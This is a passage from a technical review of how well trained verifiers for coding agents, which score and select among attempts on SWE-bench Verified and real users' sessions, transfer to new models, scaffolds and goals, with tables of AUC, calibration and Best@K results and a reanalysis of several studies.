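However, the context window does not explain the DeepSWE verifier's result well. Shum and colleagues list its window as 76,000 tokens, which should hold at least 88% of these attempts. The DeepSWE verifier reached only 66.2%, slightly below the score of a single attempt, while a verifier limited to 64,000 tokens reached 70.6%, so at least 4.4 points of the shortfall must have another cause. Possible causes include an unfamiliar policy and narrower training data, which came from only ten repositories, far fewer than SWE-RM's.

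Shum and colleagues leave out two details needed for a firmer conclusion. They don't report how long OpenHands-LM-32B's or Flash's attempts were. If OpenHands-LM-32B's were much shorter, the SWE-Gym verifier's context window alone could explain why it helped only on that model's attempts. The paper also doesn't describe how the older verifiers were run on attempts that exceeded their context windows. Those attempts could have been left unscored, cut short, or read past the length used in training, and each would cause a different kind of failure.

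Developers need to know the cause because a verifier that can't process long attempts needs a longer context window, while one that misjudges a new policy's behavior needs new training data. The SWE-Gym verifier may well need both.

### Released verifiers against general models

*Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested four released verifiers on a newer benchmark. Its main part contains 500 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, balanced between successes and failures. The SWE-Gym verifier had an AUC of 0.610, the verifier from R2E-Gym (a collection of programming tasks with its own agent) 0.643, and DeepSWE's 0.667. Wang and colleagues' rubric-supervised verifier scored 0.486, about the same as guessing.

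They also asked four general language models to judge the same attempts, without training them for the task. Their AUCs ranged from 0.694 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 0.759 for GPT-5.4, all higher than that of any released verifier. A developer with a new agent and an old verifier may therefore do better to use a current general model as the judge, if its cost is acceptable. The four models are much larger and newer than the ones inside the verifiers, and the comparison covers only AUC, not how many tasks are solved when the judge picks the attempt.

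It would be easy to read the fall in the SWE-Gym verifier's AUC, from between 0.72 and 0.78 in Shum and colleagues' test to 0.61 here, as decay with newer agents. The two benchmarks differ too much for that. Balancing successes and failures may have left fewer tasks that every attempt solves or every attempt fails, and so fewer chances to raise AUC by recognising difficulty. If so, Zeng and colleagues' figures lie closer to the ability that selection needs, and the old verifiers had less of it than their earlier AUCs suggested. (Their own verifier scored 0.810, but it reads a reference fix, which does not exist when an agent is working on an unsolved bug.)

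In one example, the DeepSWE verifier gave a working patch a score of 0.035, low enough that almost any other attempt would have been chosen over it. The patch corrected the colour of an axis label in the plotting library matplotlib and passed the tests. It added a condition inside the existing line, whereas the reference fix introduced a helper variable.

### Exchanging verifiers between two agents

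If a verifier works best on the agent it came with, two agents that swap verifiers should both do worse. Han, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide data on such a swap in *LatentSift*, a paper about reducing the compute needed for verification with a filter that reads the policy's internal states. They sampled 16 attempts per SWE-bench Verified task from each of two agents, DeepSWE and R2E-Gym, and ran each agent's attempts through a selection procedure, once with each verifier.

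The procedure has four stages. The verifier scores all the attempts and discards half of them. The software then runs the repository's existing tests on the remaining patches, followed by tests that a language model has written for the task. Finally, the verifier's scores decide among the survivors. The table gives the share of tasks solved when the procedure starts from 4, 8, 12 or 16 attempts:

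| Agent | Verifier | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 12 | K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | its own | 42.35% | 45.04% | 46.27% | 46.56% |
| R2E-Gym | DeepSWE's | 42.65% | 46.11% | 48.23% | 49.70% |
| DeepSWE | its own | 53.99% | 57.10% | 58.43% | 59.26% |
| DeepSWE | R2E-Gym's | 53.67% | 56.38% | 57.59% | 57.95% |

The DeepSWE verifier won on both agents. With 16 attempts it led by 1.31 points on its own agent and by 3.14 points on the other one. Suppose that each lead consists of a general quality difference q between the two verifiers, plus an advantage h for the verifier judging its own agent. Then

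q + h = 1.31 on the DeepSWE agent

q − h = 3.14 on the R2E-Gym agent

which gives q = 2.2 and h = −0.9. The better verifier was worth about two points, and the home advantage was slightly negative. With 500 tasks, −0.9 is probably indistinguishable from zero, but a large home advantage would have shown up.

The difference between the verifiers also grows with the number of attempts. On the R2E-Gym agent, it is 0.30 points at four attempts and more than ten times that at sixteen. A comparison at four attempts would therefore have found the two verifiers equivalent. Over the last four attempts, results improved by only 0.29 points with the agent's own verifier and by 1.47 with DeepSWE's. The smaller gain is what we would expect from a verifier that gives false high scores somewhat more often.

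It is unclear why the DeepSWE verifier is better. It builds on Qwen3-14B, a newer model than the Qwen2.5-Coder-14B used in the R2E-Gym verifier. That can't be the whole reason, because Han and colleagues trained another verifier on Qwen3-14B with a method designed for web agents, and it reached 46.56% on the R2E-Gym agent, no better than the R2E-Gym verifier. A longer context window doesn't seem to be the reason either. The R2E-Gym agent's attempts average about 23,000 tokens, which fits the R2E-Gym verifier's 32,000-token window. The DeepSWE agent's attempts average about 52,000 tokens, so the gap between the two verifiers should have been wider on those attempts, but it was narrower.

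Preferring attempts with fewer steps worked slightly better than a trained verifier as a first-stage filter for one agent, but not for another. When Han and colleagues used this rule with the R2E-Gym agent, it solved 47.60% of tasks, about a point more than when its own verifier did the filtering. That verifier still made the final choice in both cases. Preferring attempts with fewer tokens gave 45.65%. On the DeepSWE agent, both rules did worse than the agent's own verifier, with 58.39% for fewer steps and 57.24% for fewer tokens.

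The swap is weak evidence about scaffolds because the two agents differ in both policy and scaffold. DeepSWE's policy is Qwen3-32B trained with reinforcement learning, while R2E-Gym's is a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The scaffolds also share a framework and an editing interface, so a verifier that works on both might still fail on Claude Code or OpenHands.

Tests also do much of the selecting, which hides differences between verifiers. On the DeepSWE agent, the first stage kept a working patch on 97.4% of the tasks that had one when the verifier chose what to discard, and on 93.2% when the choice was random. In Han and colleagues' version of the procedure, only about four of the sixteen attempts then remained for the final choice. A verifier that ranked badly on a new agent would hurt the results much less here than in Shum and colleagues' test, where the verifier alone chose among 32 attempts.

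A third agent in the study uses CWM, an open-weight coding model that came without a verifier. Han and colleagues retrained all four comparison verifiers for it on a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. The results ranged from 53.1% to 54.2%, but they reflect the four training recipes and don't show how well frozen verifiers work on a new agent.

### Verifiers that did help an unfamiliar policy

In April 2025, OpenHands' *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 60.6% of tasks with a single attempt and 66.4% when a trained verifier helped choose among five attempts. This looks like a success on a much stronger policy. The verifier, a Qwen2.5-Coder-32B model trained on attempts at SWE-Gym tasks, predicts a value for every step of an attempt. The last step's target is 1 if the patch passes the tests and 0 if it fails. Each earlier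 target is 0.99 times the next one, so a step ten actions from the end of a successful attempt has a target of about 0.90.

The 5.8-point gain is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the verifier chooses only among patches that pass both regression tests (which check that existing functions still work) and tests that try to reproduce the bug, and OpenHands gives no figure for the tests alone. Second, the post doesn't name the policy that generated the training attempts. If Claude models produced some of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not wholly unfamiliar to the verifier. The result shows that an inexpensive combination of tests and a verifier was useful on a strong model, but we don't know how much the verifier contributed.

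The best evidence for transfer comes from Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*. They trained a verifier on 80,000 attempts in the SWE-agent scaffold, all by successive versions of a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B, and then used it to select among GPT-4o's attempts in the same scaffold, without using tests. Each training prompt named the model version that had produced the attempt. For GPT-4o, they entered "gpt-4o", a name that appeared in none of the training prompts.

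They ran this experiment on 50 randomly chosen SWE-bench Verified tasks, with five attempts at each:

| Policy | Single attempt | Best@5 | Pass@5 | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, one run per attempt | 16.2% | 27.2% | 33.6% | 63% |
| Qwen, rerun until it submits a patch | 22.8% | 32.3% | 41.8% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 34.0% | 46.0% | 50% |

The last column is the selection gain divided by the largest possible gain, (Best@5 − single attempt) / (Pass@5 − single attempt). For GPT-4o this is 12/24, so the verifier achieved half of the possible gain on a policy it was not trained on. On its own policy it achieved half or somewhat more, depending on whether the agent was allowed to start again after running out of room. GPT-4o's Best@5 of 34% is 17 of 50 tasks, and Zainullina and colleagues made the selection only once to save money. Two more or two fewer solved tasks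 would change the share to 67% or 33%. These results are compatible with a moderate loss in transfer, but a complete loss, like that of the SWE-Gym verifier on the Qwen3-Coder models, would be surprising.

The verifier did less well at recognising good intermediate steps in GPT-4o's attempts. Its average scores for successful Qwen attempts rose as the work progressed, but those for successful GPT-4o attempts stagnated in the middle. Zainullina and colleagues suggest this may be because the verifier's training data lacked GPT-4o attempts. Even so, using the verifier to choose among four candidate actions at each step raised GPT-4o's single-attempt success rate from 22.0% to 29.2%. Adding a final choice among five such attempts raised the rate to 40%.

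Nebius' *Leveraging training and search for better software engineering agents* (2024), an earlier account of this project, describes a verifier trained on 21,000 attempts. Giving that verifier more attempts to choose from did not always improve its choices, even when the attempts came from the team's own policy. Nebius attributes this to occasional unfamiliar attempts that the verifier scored too highly. With the later verifier, trained on 80,000 attempts, the success rate kept rising as the number of attempts to choose from grew, over the whole range tested. The training method also changed, but Shum and colleagues saw the same benefit from more training data.

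There are three possible reasons why this verifier transferred to GPT-4o while the SWE-Gym verifier failed on the Qwen3-Coder models. The first is the policies' relative strength. GPT-4o and the fine-tuned Qwen solved almost the same share of tasks, 22.0% and 22.8%, so GPT-4o's failures were probably about as crude as those in the verifier's training data. By contrast, Pan and colleagues' SWE-Gym agent solved 20.6% of its tasks, while the Qwen3-Coder models solve 51.6% and 67.0%. SWE-RM's success on the weaker OpenHands-LM-32B also fits this explanation. Second, Zainullina and colleagues trained on thirty times as many attempts as Pan and colleagues. Third, the context window may matter, if GPT-4o's attempts were shorter than those of the later models. None of these studies varied one factor while holding the others fixed.

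### Changing only the scaffold, and the newest models

A clean test of whether a verifier transfers across scaffolds would run one policy on the same tasks in two scaffolds, then give both sets of attempts to a verifier trained on attempts from only one scaffold. A search found no such experiment. Hu and Chong trained their verifier on attempts by a single policy in OpenHands and left training data from other combinations of model and scaffold to future work.

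The comparison is feasible because other researchers already produce the attempts it needs. *LEGO-RL* ran the same Qwen3.5-35B model in OpenHands, Claude Code and OpenCode, and the model's initial success rate differed between them. The paper also reports that KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev, a coding model trained from Qwen3.6-35B, scored 3.4 points higher than its parent in Claude Code but 0.4 points lower in OpenHands. A policy's gains from training can therefore depend on the scaffold. We don't know whether the same is true of verifiers, because *LEGO-RL* didn't test any.

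Shum and colleagues' results are weak evidence that it may hold less strongly. Every attempt in their test came from OpenHands. The SWE-Gym verifier was trained on OpenHands attempts, while the DeepSWE verifier belongs to an agent with a different scaffold. The DeepSWE verifier still beat the SWE-Gym verifier on all three policies, by 3.0, 2.0 and 0.8 points, which suggests that familiarity with the scaffold wasn't decisive. An unfamiliar format could still do harm, because the DeepSWE verifier's longer window may have made up for it. But the result suggests that a developer choosing between two released verifiers shouldn't prefer one merely because it comes from the matching scaffold.

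The search also found no test of a frozen trajectory verifier on models released in late 2026. The policies in the selection experiments above date from 2024 and 2025. The strongest, Qwen3-Coder-Max, is the one on which neither older verifier gave a gain.

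## Benchmark-trained verifiers on real users' sessions and on a second model

The evaluations of frozen verifiers counted an attempt as successful if its patch passed a benchmark's tests. Much of the work developers give coding agents has no such tests, and users often change their request halfway through. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang and colleagues checked whether a verifier trained only on benchmark attempts can judge this kind of work. They also compared several verifiers on attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both running in the OpenHands scaffold.

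### Labels from real sessions

One conversation with a coding agent can contain many requests, so Wang and colleagues split conversations into *segments*. A segment begins with a user's request and ends when the agent signals that it has finished. It is the counterpart of a benchmark trajectory and averages 38,000 tokens.

They used two signs of success. One is whether developers merged the pull request that the segment contributed to. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that other developers review before it becomes part of the project. All segments linked to the same pull request get the same label, so a useless segment counts as a success if later work got the request merged.

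The other sign is code survival, which Wang and colleagues compute separately for each segment from its commits, the sets of changes that the agent saved:

survival = lines from the segment's commits that remain in the final merged changes / all lines changed in those commits

If an agent's commits changed 100 lines and 75 of those changes are in the merged version, survival is 0.75.

Only about 6% of segments have a merge label and 4% a survival label, partly because Wang and colleagues left a segment unlabelled if they could not clearly trace a commit to it. They reserved about a fifth of the labelled segments for testing (1,547 with merge labels and 1,083 with survival labels), which leaves roughly 6,000 merge-labelled and 4,000 survival-labelled segments for training. The whole collection must therefore contain more than 100,000 segments.

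### Rubrics as additional labels

To use the other segments, Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate all of them with the 24 features mentioned earlier, which they call rubrics. Thirteen describe the agent's behaviour, such as misunderstanding the user's goal, skipping tests or adding functions nobody asked for. Nine describe the user's next message, such as a correction or a request to undo the work, and two describe infrastructure faults.

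The verifier is a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with an added output layer that predicts the rubrics and the chance of success together. The rubric outputs are trained on every segment, and the success output only on the labelled ones. Training the verifier to recognise untested or unfinished work is meant to make it rely less on a particular model's writing style.

Wang and colleagues tried three ways of learning from survival, the fraction of a segment's lines that survived. The strict version counts a segment as a success only if every line survived, and the lenient version if at least half did. The numeric version predicts the fraction itself.

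The strict verifier reproduced the annotations fairly well, with an average AUC of 0.78 on new segments. It was best at detecting loops (0.94) and much weaker at detecting misused tools (0.66). These figures measure agreement with the language model that wrote the annotations, and nobody checked whether the annotations were right.

### From SWE-Gym to real sessions

For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained a verifier on SWE-Gym trajectories alone. The other verifiers had both SWE-Gym and real sessions in their training data. The table gives each one's AUC on the reserved real segments:

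| Training data and labels | AUC for merging | AUC for survival |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym only | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| With real sessions, outcome only | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| With real sessions, outcome and rubrics | 0.58 | 0.69 strict, 0.54 lenient, 0.51 numeric |

The SWE-Gym verifier could not predict either outcome. With test sets of this size, chance can move an AUC by about 0.02, so its AUC of 0.48 is consistent with guessing. Its AUC of 0.45 suggests that it tended to score segments slightly higher when their code did not survive.

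Training on real sessions clearly helped, but the comparison doesn't show that their realism was the reason. The SWE-Gym verifier was trained on only 4,238 trajectories, about half as many labelled examples as the outcome-only verifiers had, and Shum and colleagues found that verifiers trained on fewer than about 5,000 can be unreliable even on benchmark attempts. The real-session verifiers were also tested on segments from the same collection as their training data. If segments from one pull request ended up in both the training and test sets, their shared label would inflate the merge scores.

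Adding rubrics did not consistently help on real sessions. It lowered the AUC for merging from 0.64 to 0.58. For survival, it raised the AUC from 0.65 to 0.69 in the strict version, but the other two versions did far worse than the verifier without rubrics.

This also weakens the conclusion that survival is a better label than merging. OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026), a blog post about the same work, calls survival the stronger training signal because it led to an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.58 for merging. Both figures are for verifiers with rubrics, and the 0.69 is from the best of the three survival versions. Without rubrics, the two labels led to almost the same AUC, 0.65 and 0.64.

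### Are passing tests and keeping code the same goal?

A verifier trained on SWE-Gym learns to predict whether a patch will pass tests. Wang and colleagues used it to predict whether people would merge or keep the code. If these outcomes differ, the verifier would lose some accuracy even if the change in trajectories did not affect it.

For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified repositories review 296 AI-written pull requests without telling them the source. After adjusting for the maintainers' strictness, METR found that they would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. The adjustment was needed because they accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that had actually been merged. Their objections ranged from poor style to a failure to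 fix the bug. In a small check of patches that had failed, the tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch on only one of 27 issues.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the accuracy lost to the change of goal. Suppose that 70 of 100 attempts pass the tests, and that maintainers accept 35 of those and one of the 30 failures:

| | Maintainers accept | Maintainers reject |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests | 35 | 35 |
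| Fails the tests | 1 | 29 |

A verifier that predicted the test results perfectly would have an AUC of only about 0.71 for the maintainers' decisions. One with an AUC of 0.59 for test results, which is what the SWE-Gym verifier achieved on SWE-bench, would fall to about 0.54 if its scores depended on nothing but the test results. Wang and colleagues measured 0.48 and 0.45. The change of goal could therefore account for about half of the fall in AUC, or somewhat less, and something else must account for the rest. (The estimate is rough because METR's maintainers judged a single submission, while developers in real sessions can ask for changes. About 75% of the merge-labelled segments belonged to pull requests that were eventually merged.)

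The link between the rubrics and success may also have changed. As the theory section described, loops and missing tests predict failure on SWE-bench but not in real sessions. Unfinished code went with a 21-point drop in success on both SWE-bench and SWE-Gym but made no difference in real use. One likely reason is that a user can ask for the missing part in the next message and keep the code already written. Misunderstanding the user's goal went with a 25-point drop on SWE-bench but only a 5-point drop in real sessions. Adding functions that nobody had requested went with slightly more success in real use. In real sessions, a verifier that had learned to penalise all of these on SWE-Gym would have few useful signals and would sometimes penalise the wrong segments.

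In real sessions, segments succeeded 13 points less often when the user then asked the agent to remove or undo something. Such a request is one of the strongest signs of whether a segment succeeded, but benchmark tasks have no user to make it.

Survival is an imperfect measure of good work. If a user asks for one design, receives it and then decides on another, the first segment has low survival even though the agent did what the user wanted. Researchers also define survival differently. *SWE-chat* (2026) measures how much of the agent's code the human kept unchanged in a commit, while Wang and colleagues measure how much of the committed code remains at the merge. Others follow code after it enters a project, and their results also depend on the method. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) compared code written by agents under human supervision with human code in 44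 versions of the same analysis. The supervised code lasted longer in 24 of them, mostly because of one product, GitHub Copilot.

In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025), users were 7.8% less satisfied with an agent running GPT-5 than with one running Claude Sonnet 4. Differences in user ratings between models did not always match differences in their scores on seven benchmarks.

Still, the goals overlap. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B, a coding model that had solved 46.6% of SWE-bench Verified, on three sets of 3,673 segments each from real users' sessions. Training on randomly chosen segments gave a score of 46.2%, while training on segments whose code users had kept in full gave 50.4%, so the kept code was better material for learning to pass tests. Segments chosen by the verifier gave 47.8%, a gain of eight tasks over the random set, which is too few to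 be sure that the verifier's choice helped.

### From Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.5

Both policies made four attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task, and tests decided which attempts succeeded, so this comparison involves no change of goal. The table shows the selection gain in percentage points on mixed-outcome tasks. The last column covers all eight attempts together:

| Verifier | Sonnet 4.5, four attempts | Opus 4.5, four attempts | Both, eight attempts |
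|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym only | +3.9 | −8.8 | −12.3 |
| Outcome only | +7.0 | −8.1 | +5.7 |
| Rubrics, strict | +3.9 | +2.6 | +15.9 |
| Rubrics, lenient | +1.8 | −1.2 | +14.2 |
| Rubrics, numeric | +1.8 | +0.4 | −12.3 |

The outcome-only verifier here is the one trained on survival. Wang and colleagues conclude that it relied on cues specific to Sonnet, and that a verifier trained with rubrics learns to recognise failures that look the same in both models. The strict rubric verifier's results fit this account, because it is the only one with clear gains in all three columns.

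Of the other two rubric verifiers, the lenient one was slightly worse than random on Opus, and the numeric one had the same large loss on the combined attempts as the verifier that had seen no real sessions. All three used the same rubrics and differed only in how they learned from survival, so rubrics alone don't make a verifier robust.

Most of the single-model gains are also too small to interpret. Only 148 tasks had mixed outcomes across the eight attempts, and on that many tasks a random selector would typically land about four points above or below its expected result. The strict verifier's gain of 2.6 points on Opus is well within that range, so it is weak evidence of a real improvement. The losses of 8.1 and 8.8 points are about twice the typical chance deviation, so they are more likely to be real.

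The verifiers differ less on mean reciprocal rank, which gives a task 1 point if the top-ranked attempt succeeds, 1/2 if the first success is ranked second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on. On Opus, the strict rubric verifier averaged 0.74 and the outcome-only verifier 0.72.

The strongest evidence for rubrics comes from the verifiers trained on merging. Without rubrics, the attempts that such a verifier chose from all eight solved 57.1% of the mixed-outcome tasks, about the same as a random pick. With rubrics, they solved 72.1%. Rubrics also greatly improved selection on the combined attempts for the strict and lenient survival verifiers.

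Every verifier in the table did worse on Opus than on Sonnet, as we would expect if a stronger model's errors are harder to detect. This is weak evidence for that hypothesis because the five verifiers share a base model and much of their training data, so they may make the same mistakes.

### Choosing an attempt or choosing a model?

The last column of the table is puzzling. The strict verifier gained only 3.9 and 2.6 points when choosing among each model's attempts separately, but 15.9 when choosing among both models' attempts together. The numeric verifier was slightly better than random on each model separately, but far worse than random on the two together. The larger number of attempts can't be the reason, since the strict verifier gained 14.8 points when choosing among only four attempts drawn at random from the combined eight.

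A preference for one model's attempts would produce this pattern. Wang and colleagues don't report how often each verifier chose Opus, so what follows is an inference from their published results.

The two models do equally well on tasks where all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, so any difference between their overall solve rates must come from the 148 mixed-outcome tasks. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in this scaffold, Opus 4.5 solved 76.6% of the benchmark and Sonnet 4.5 solved 72.8%. That 3.8-point difference over all 500 tasks equals 12.8 points on the 148 mixed ones. A random pick takes half its attempts from each model, so a verifier that always chose Opus, using no other information, would score 6.4 points above a random pick, and one that always chose Sonnet would score 6.4 points below.

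The real advantage may have been larger. Let h be the gain from always choosing Opus, and suppose that each verifier first picks its preferred model and then chooses among that model's four attempts as well as it did in the single-model test. Then

combined gain = h + gain on Opus, if it prefers Opus

combined gain = −h + gain on Sonnet, if it prefers Sonnet

Solving for h gives similar values for all five verifiers:

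| Verifier | Preferred model | Implied h |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym only | Sonnet | 16.2 |
| Outcome only | Opus | 13.8 |
| Rubrics, strict | Opus | 13.3 |
| Rubrics, lenient | Opus | 15.4 |
| Rubrics, numeric | Sonnet | 14.1 |

With h set to 14.5, the formula predicts every combined result to within two points. It also does well on smaller samples. Two attempts drawn at random from the eight come from different models 4/7 of the time, so a pure preference for one model should raise or lower the result by about 8.3 points. The strict verifier gained 8.9 points and the SWE-Gym verifier lost 8.6. The numeric verifier lost only 4.2, so its preference for Sonnet was probably weaker than the formula assumes.

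The main objection is that an h of 14.5 requires Opus to have solved about 8.6 points more of the whole benchmark than Sonnet, over twice the published difference. Sonnet may have done worse in these runs than its published rate. A random pick from Wang and colleagues' attempts solves 73.2% of all 500 tasks, 1.5 points below the 74.7% average of the two published rates. If Sonnet accounts for the whole shortfall, the difference between the models was 6.8 points and h was about 11.5. Sonnet's solve rate does vary with the set-up, and was only 64.6% in an older version of OpenHands. If the shortfall was in Opus's attempts instead, h would be close to 1 and a preference for one model would explain very little. The single-model gains may also cover somewhat different tasks from the combined gains.

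If the inference is right, the 15.9-point gain comes mostly from selecting the stronger model's attempts. A developer could get that part of the gain by running only Opus, with no verifier. Over all 500 tasks, the whole gain is only about 4.7 points. The worst result, the SWE-Gym verifier's 12.3-point loss, would likewise come mainly from selecting the weaker model's attempts, perhaps because they looked more like its training data. On Sonnet alone, that verifier gained 3.9 points, as much as the strict rubric verifier. The inference would not explain its poor result on Opus.

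AUC, which pools attempts at different tasks, did not show these differences. The SWE-Gym verifier's AUC on SWE-bench was 0.59, which looks better than guessing. The outcome-only, strict and numeric verifiers all had an AUC of 0.62, but the attempts they chose from the combined eight solved 63.6%, 73.8% and 45.6% of the mixed-outcome tasks, respectively.

Wang and colleagues also used the scores for early stopping, where the agent retries until an attempt scores above 0.5 or it has made eight attempts. With the strict verifier, this solved 17.7 points more of the mixed-outcome tasks than random selection and took only 1.35 attempts on average. But the SWE-Gym verifier also gained 12.9 points under this rule, even though its top-ranked attempts were much worse than random picks. Scores that rank attempts so badly seem unlikely to explain a gain that large, so the early-stopping results are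 weak evidence that a verifier ranks attempts well.

OpenHands has since released a verifier of this kind, a 4-billion-parameter model that predicts success and 25 rubric features. The company switches it on automatically for customers who use its own model service, although it labels the feature "highly experimental".

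## Experiments that vary the verifier's training data

The released verifiers in the earlier tests differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of their training data. A cleaner experiment is to train several verifiers the same way on different sets of trajectories and have them all choose among the same attempts. Any difference in their results then comes from the training data or chance.

Chance alone can produce a difference of more than a percentage point between two verifiers. Suppose two equally good verifiers choose among the same attempts at the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and on 50 tasks one picks a successful attempt and the other a failed one. Each verifier is equally likely to be the one that picks the success on any of those tasks, so their totals would typically differ by about √50, or 7 tasks, which is 1.4 percentage points. Most of the differences between training sets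 below are less than twice that.

### Mixing on-policy and off-policy trajectories

Pan and colleagues split their SWE-Gym training set by the model that produced each trajectory. They trained one verifier on the whole set, one on trajectories from the fine-tuned Qwen agent, and one on trajectories from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each verifier then chose among up to eight attempts by the Qwen agent.

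When the verifier was trained on the full mixture, the share of tasks solved rose to about 27% at eight attempts. When it was trained only on the outside models' trajectories, the share levelled off early at about 22%, barely above the 20.6% that the agent solves in a single attempt. Training on the Qwen agent's own trajectories gave what Pan and colleagues call a moderate but limited improvement. They conclude that a verifier benefits most from a diverse training set that combines on-policy and off-policy examples.

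Size could explain the results as well as diversity, because the mixture is also the largest training set. If each part kept its own failures, the sets contained 2,636, 1,750 and 886 trajectories, and the results seem to follow that order.

The outside models' trajectories may also have been poor training data. At least a quarter of these models' failed attempts ended within nine messages, while 95% of their successes took 19 or more. A verifier trained on them could separate many failures from successes just by rejecting very short attempts, which would not help it choose among longer ones. The 22% may therefore reflect these particular trajectories more than off-policy data in general.

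The training method also mattered. The comparison above updated all of the model's weights. When Pan and colleagues instead used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones, Best@8 rose from 27.2% to 29.8% on the same data. They suggest that LoRA keeps the model from overfitting a small training set. The gain required no new trajectories and was about half as large as the gain from replacing the worst training set with the best.

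On-policy data alone can be enough for a verifier that judges only one policy. For the MoatlessTools scaffold, Pan and colleagues trained verifiers only on the policy's own attempts, keeping at most two successes per task so that easy tasks wouldn't dominate. On SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 tasks, using the larger verifier to choose among eight attempts raised the success rate from 19.7% to 26.3%.

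### How many trajectories?

Shum and colleagues had enough data to vary the amount of training data separately. To train SWE-RM, they ran Qwen3-Coder-Flash, Qwen3-Coder-Max and Claude Sonnet 4 in OpenHands and SWE-agent and collected over 400,000 trajectories of up to 100 turns each. They dropped attempts that were incomplete or had faulty tool calls. They also dropped tasks on which no attempt succeeded, since these may have unclear descriptions or unfair tests. About 100,000 trajectories remained.

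The base model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at a time. Training made one pass through the data and took about 20 hours on four H100 nodes, or about 640 GPU-hours if each node had the usual eight GPUs.

They repeated the training on random subsets of different sizes. Verifiers trained on fewer than about 5,000 trajectories could make worse choices when given more attempts to choose from, while those trained on more than 20,000 generally kept improving. Beyond about 25,000 trajectories, more data improved selection little but continued to improve calibration. A verifier trained on 500 trajectories had a calibration error of 0.481, about seven times that of one trained on 100,000.

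The SWE-Gym verifier was trained on 2,636 trajectories and the R2E-Gym verifier on 3,321. With training sets of this size, giving the verifier more attempts to choose from can make results worse. If such a verifier fails on a new agent, the cause may therefore be too little training data rather than the new agent. The amount of data needed probably differs between projects, though, since the Nebius verifier's selections were still erratic after it was trained on 21,000 trajectories.

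### Does the verifier need the new policy's own attempts?

Shum and colleagues also trained verifiers on attempts by the policy to be judged, on attempts by Claude Sonnet 4, and on a mixture:

| Training trajectories | AUC (Flash / Max) | Calibration error (Flash / Max) | Best@32 (Flash / Max) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 0.785 / 0.727 | 0.148 / 0.067 | 58.6% / 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 only | 0.778 / 0.728 | 0.113 / 0.145 | 58.2% / 70.6% |
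| Mixed | 0.804 / 0.751 | 0.033 / 0.082 | 59.6% / 70.2% |

They prefer the mixture for its balance across the three measures. It has the highest AUC on both policies, but pooled AUC is a poor measure of selection. In selection, the mixture did better than on-policy data by five tasks on Flash and worse by four on Max, but both differences are too small to trust.

The Claude-only row is more relevant to reuse. A verifier trained only on Claude data improved on a single attempt by 6.6 points on Flash and 3.6 on Max, compared with 7.0 and 4.0 for a verifier trained on the policy's own attempts. The Claude-only verifier therefore kept at least 90% of the gain on policies absent from its training data, and the remaining difference was two tasks out of 500 in each case.

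This is the most direct evidence so far that a change of policy alone can do very little harm to a verifier's performance. It also makes unfamiliar writing style or work habits a less likely explanation for the SWE-Gym verifier's failure on the same two policies. Too little training data, a short context window and a large difference in strength between the old and new policies are all more likely explanations. Claude Sonnet 4 and the Qwen3-Coder models appeared within a few months of each other in 2025, so the comparison doesn't cover a jump from a weak policy to a much stronger one. The training data also included the scaffold used in the test.

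### The balance of successes and failures

Shum and colleagues varied the ratio of successful to failed trajectories while keeping the total amount of data fixed. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows how far the success rate in the training data is from Max's success rate of 67.0%.

| Successes : failures | Best@32, Flash | Best@32, Max | Calibration error, Max | Mismatch in success rate, Max |
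|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 62.0% | 71.0% | 0.121 | 0.00 |
| 1:1 | 60.8% | 70.2% | 0.157 | 0.17 |
| 1:2 | 61.0% | 69.4% | 0.371 | 0.34 |
| 1:4 | 61.6% | 71.8% | 0.299 | 0.47 |
| 1:8 | 60.2% | 70.6% | 0.541 | 0.56 |

They adopted 2:1 because it was generally best and uses every available success while needing fewer failures. The evidence that it improves selection is weak. The results span 1.8 points for Flash and 2.4 for Max, in no consistent order, and 1:4 was better than 2:1 on Max.

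The ratio has a much larger effect on calibration, and label shift explains most but not all of it. The 1:4 verifier did better than its mismatch suggests, and on Flash, 2:1 was better calibrated than 1:1 (0.080 against 0.132), although 1:1 is closer to Flash's success rate. Still, for an agent that rarely succeeds, a developer should choose a different ratio or correct the scores afterwards.

Some developers instead balance the data within each task, pairing every success with a failure at the same task so that the task's difficulty can't predict the label. In theory, this should teach the verifier to distinguish good attempts from bad ones at the same task, as selection requires. Han and colleagues compared a verifier trained on such pairs with the standard DeepSWE verifier, which has the same base model, in their four-stage selection procedure. With 16 attempts, the procedure solved 0.5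 points fewer tasks with the paired verifier on the DeepSWE agent and 1.3 points fewer on the R2E-Gym agent. When they used both recipes to train Llama-3.1-8B verifiers for the CWM agent, the paired version led to 1.1 points fewer. These differences are small, and tests do much of the selecting in that procedure, but the results don't support pairing.

### Mixing task sources

For their next comparison, Shum and colleagues took training tasks from SWE-Gym, SWE-rebench and SWE-smith. SWE-rebench uses an automated pipeline to gather real GitHub issues, while SWE-smith contains bugs inserted automatically into working code.

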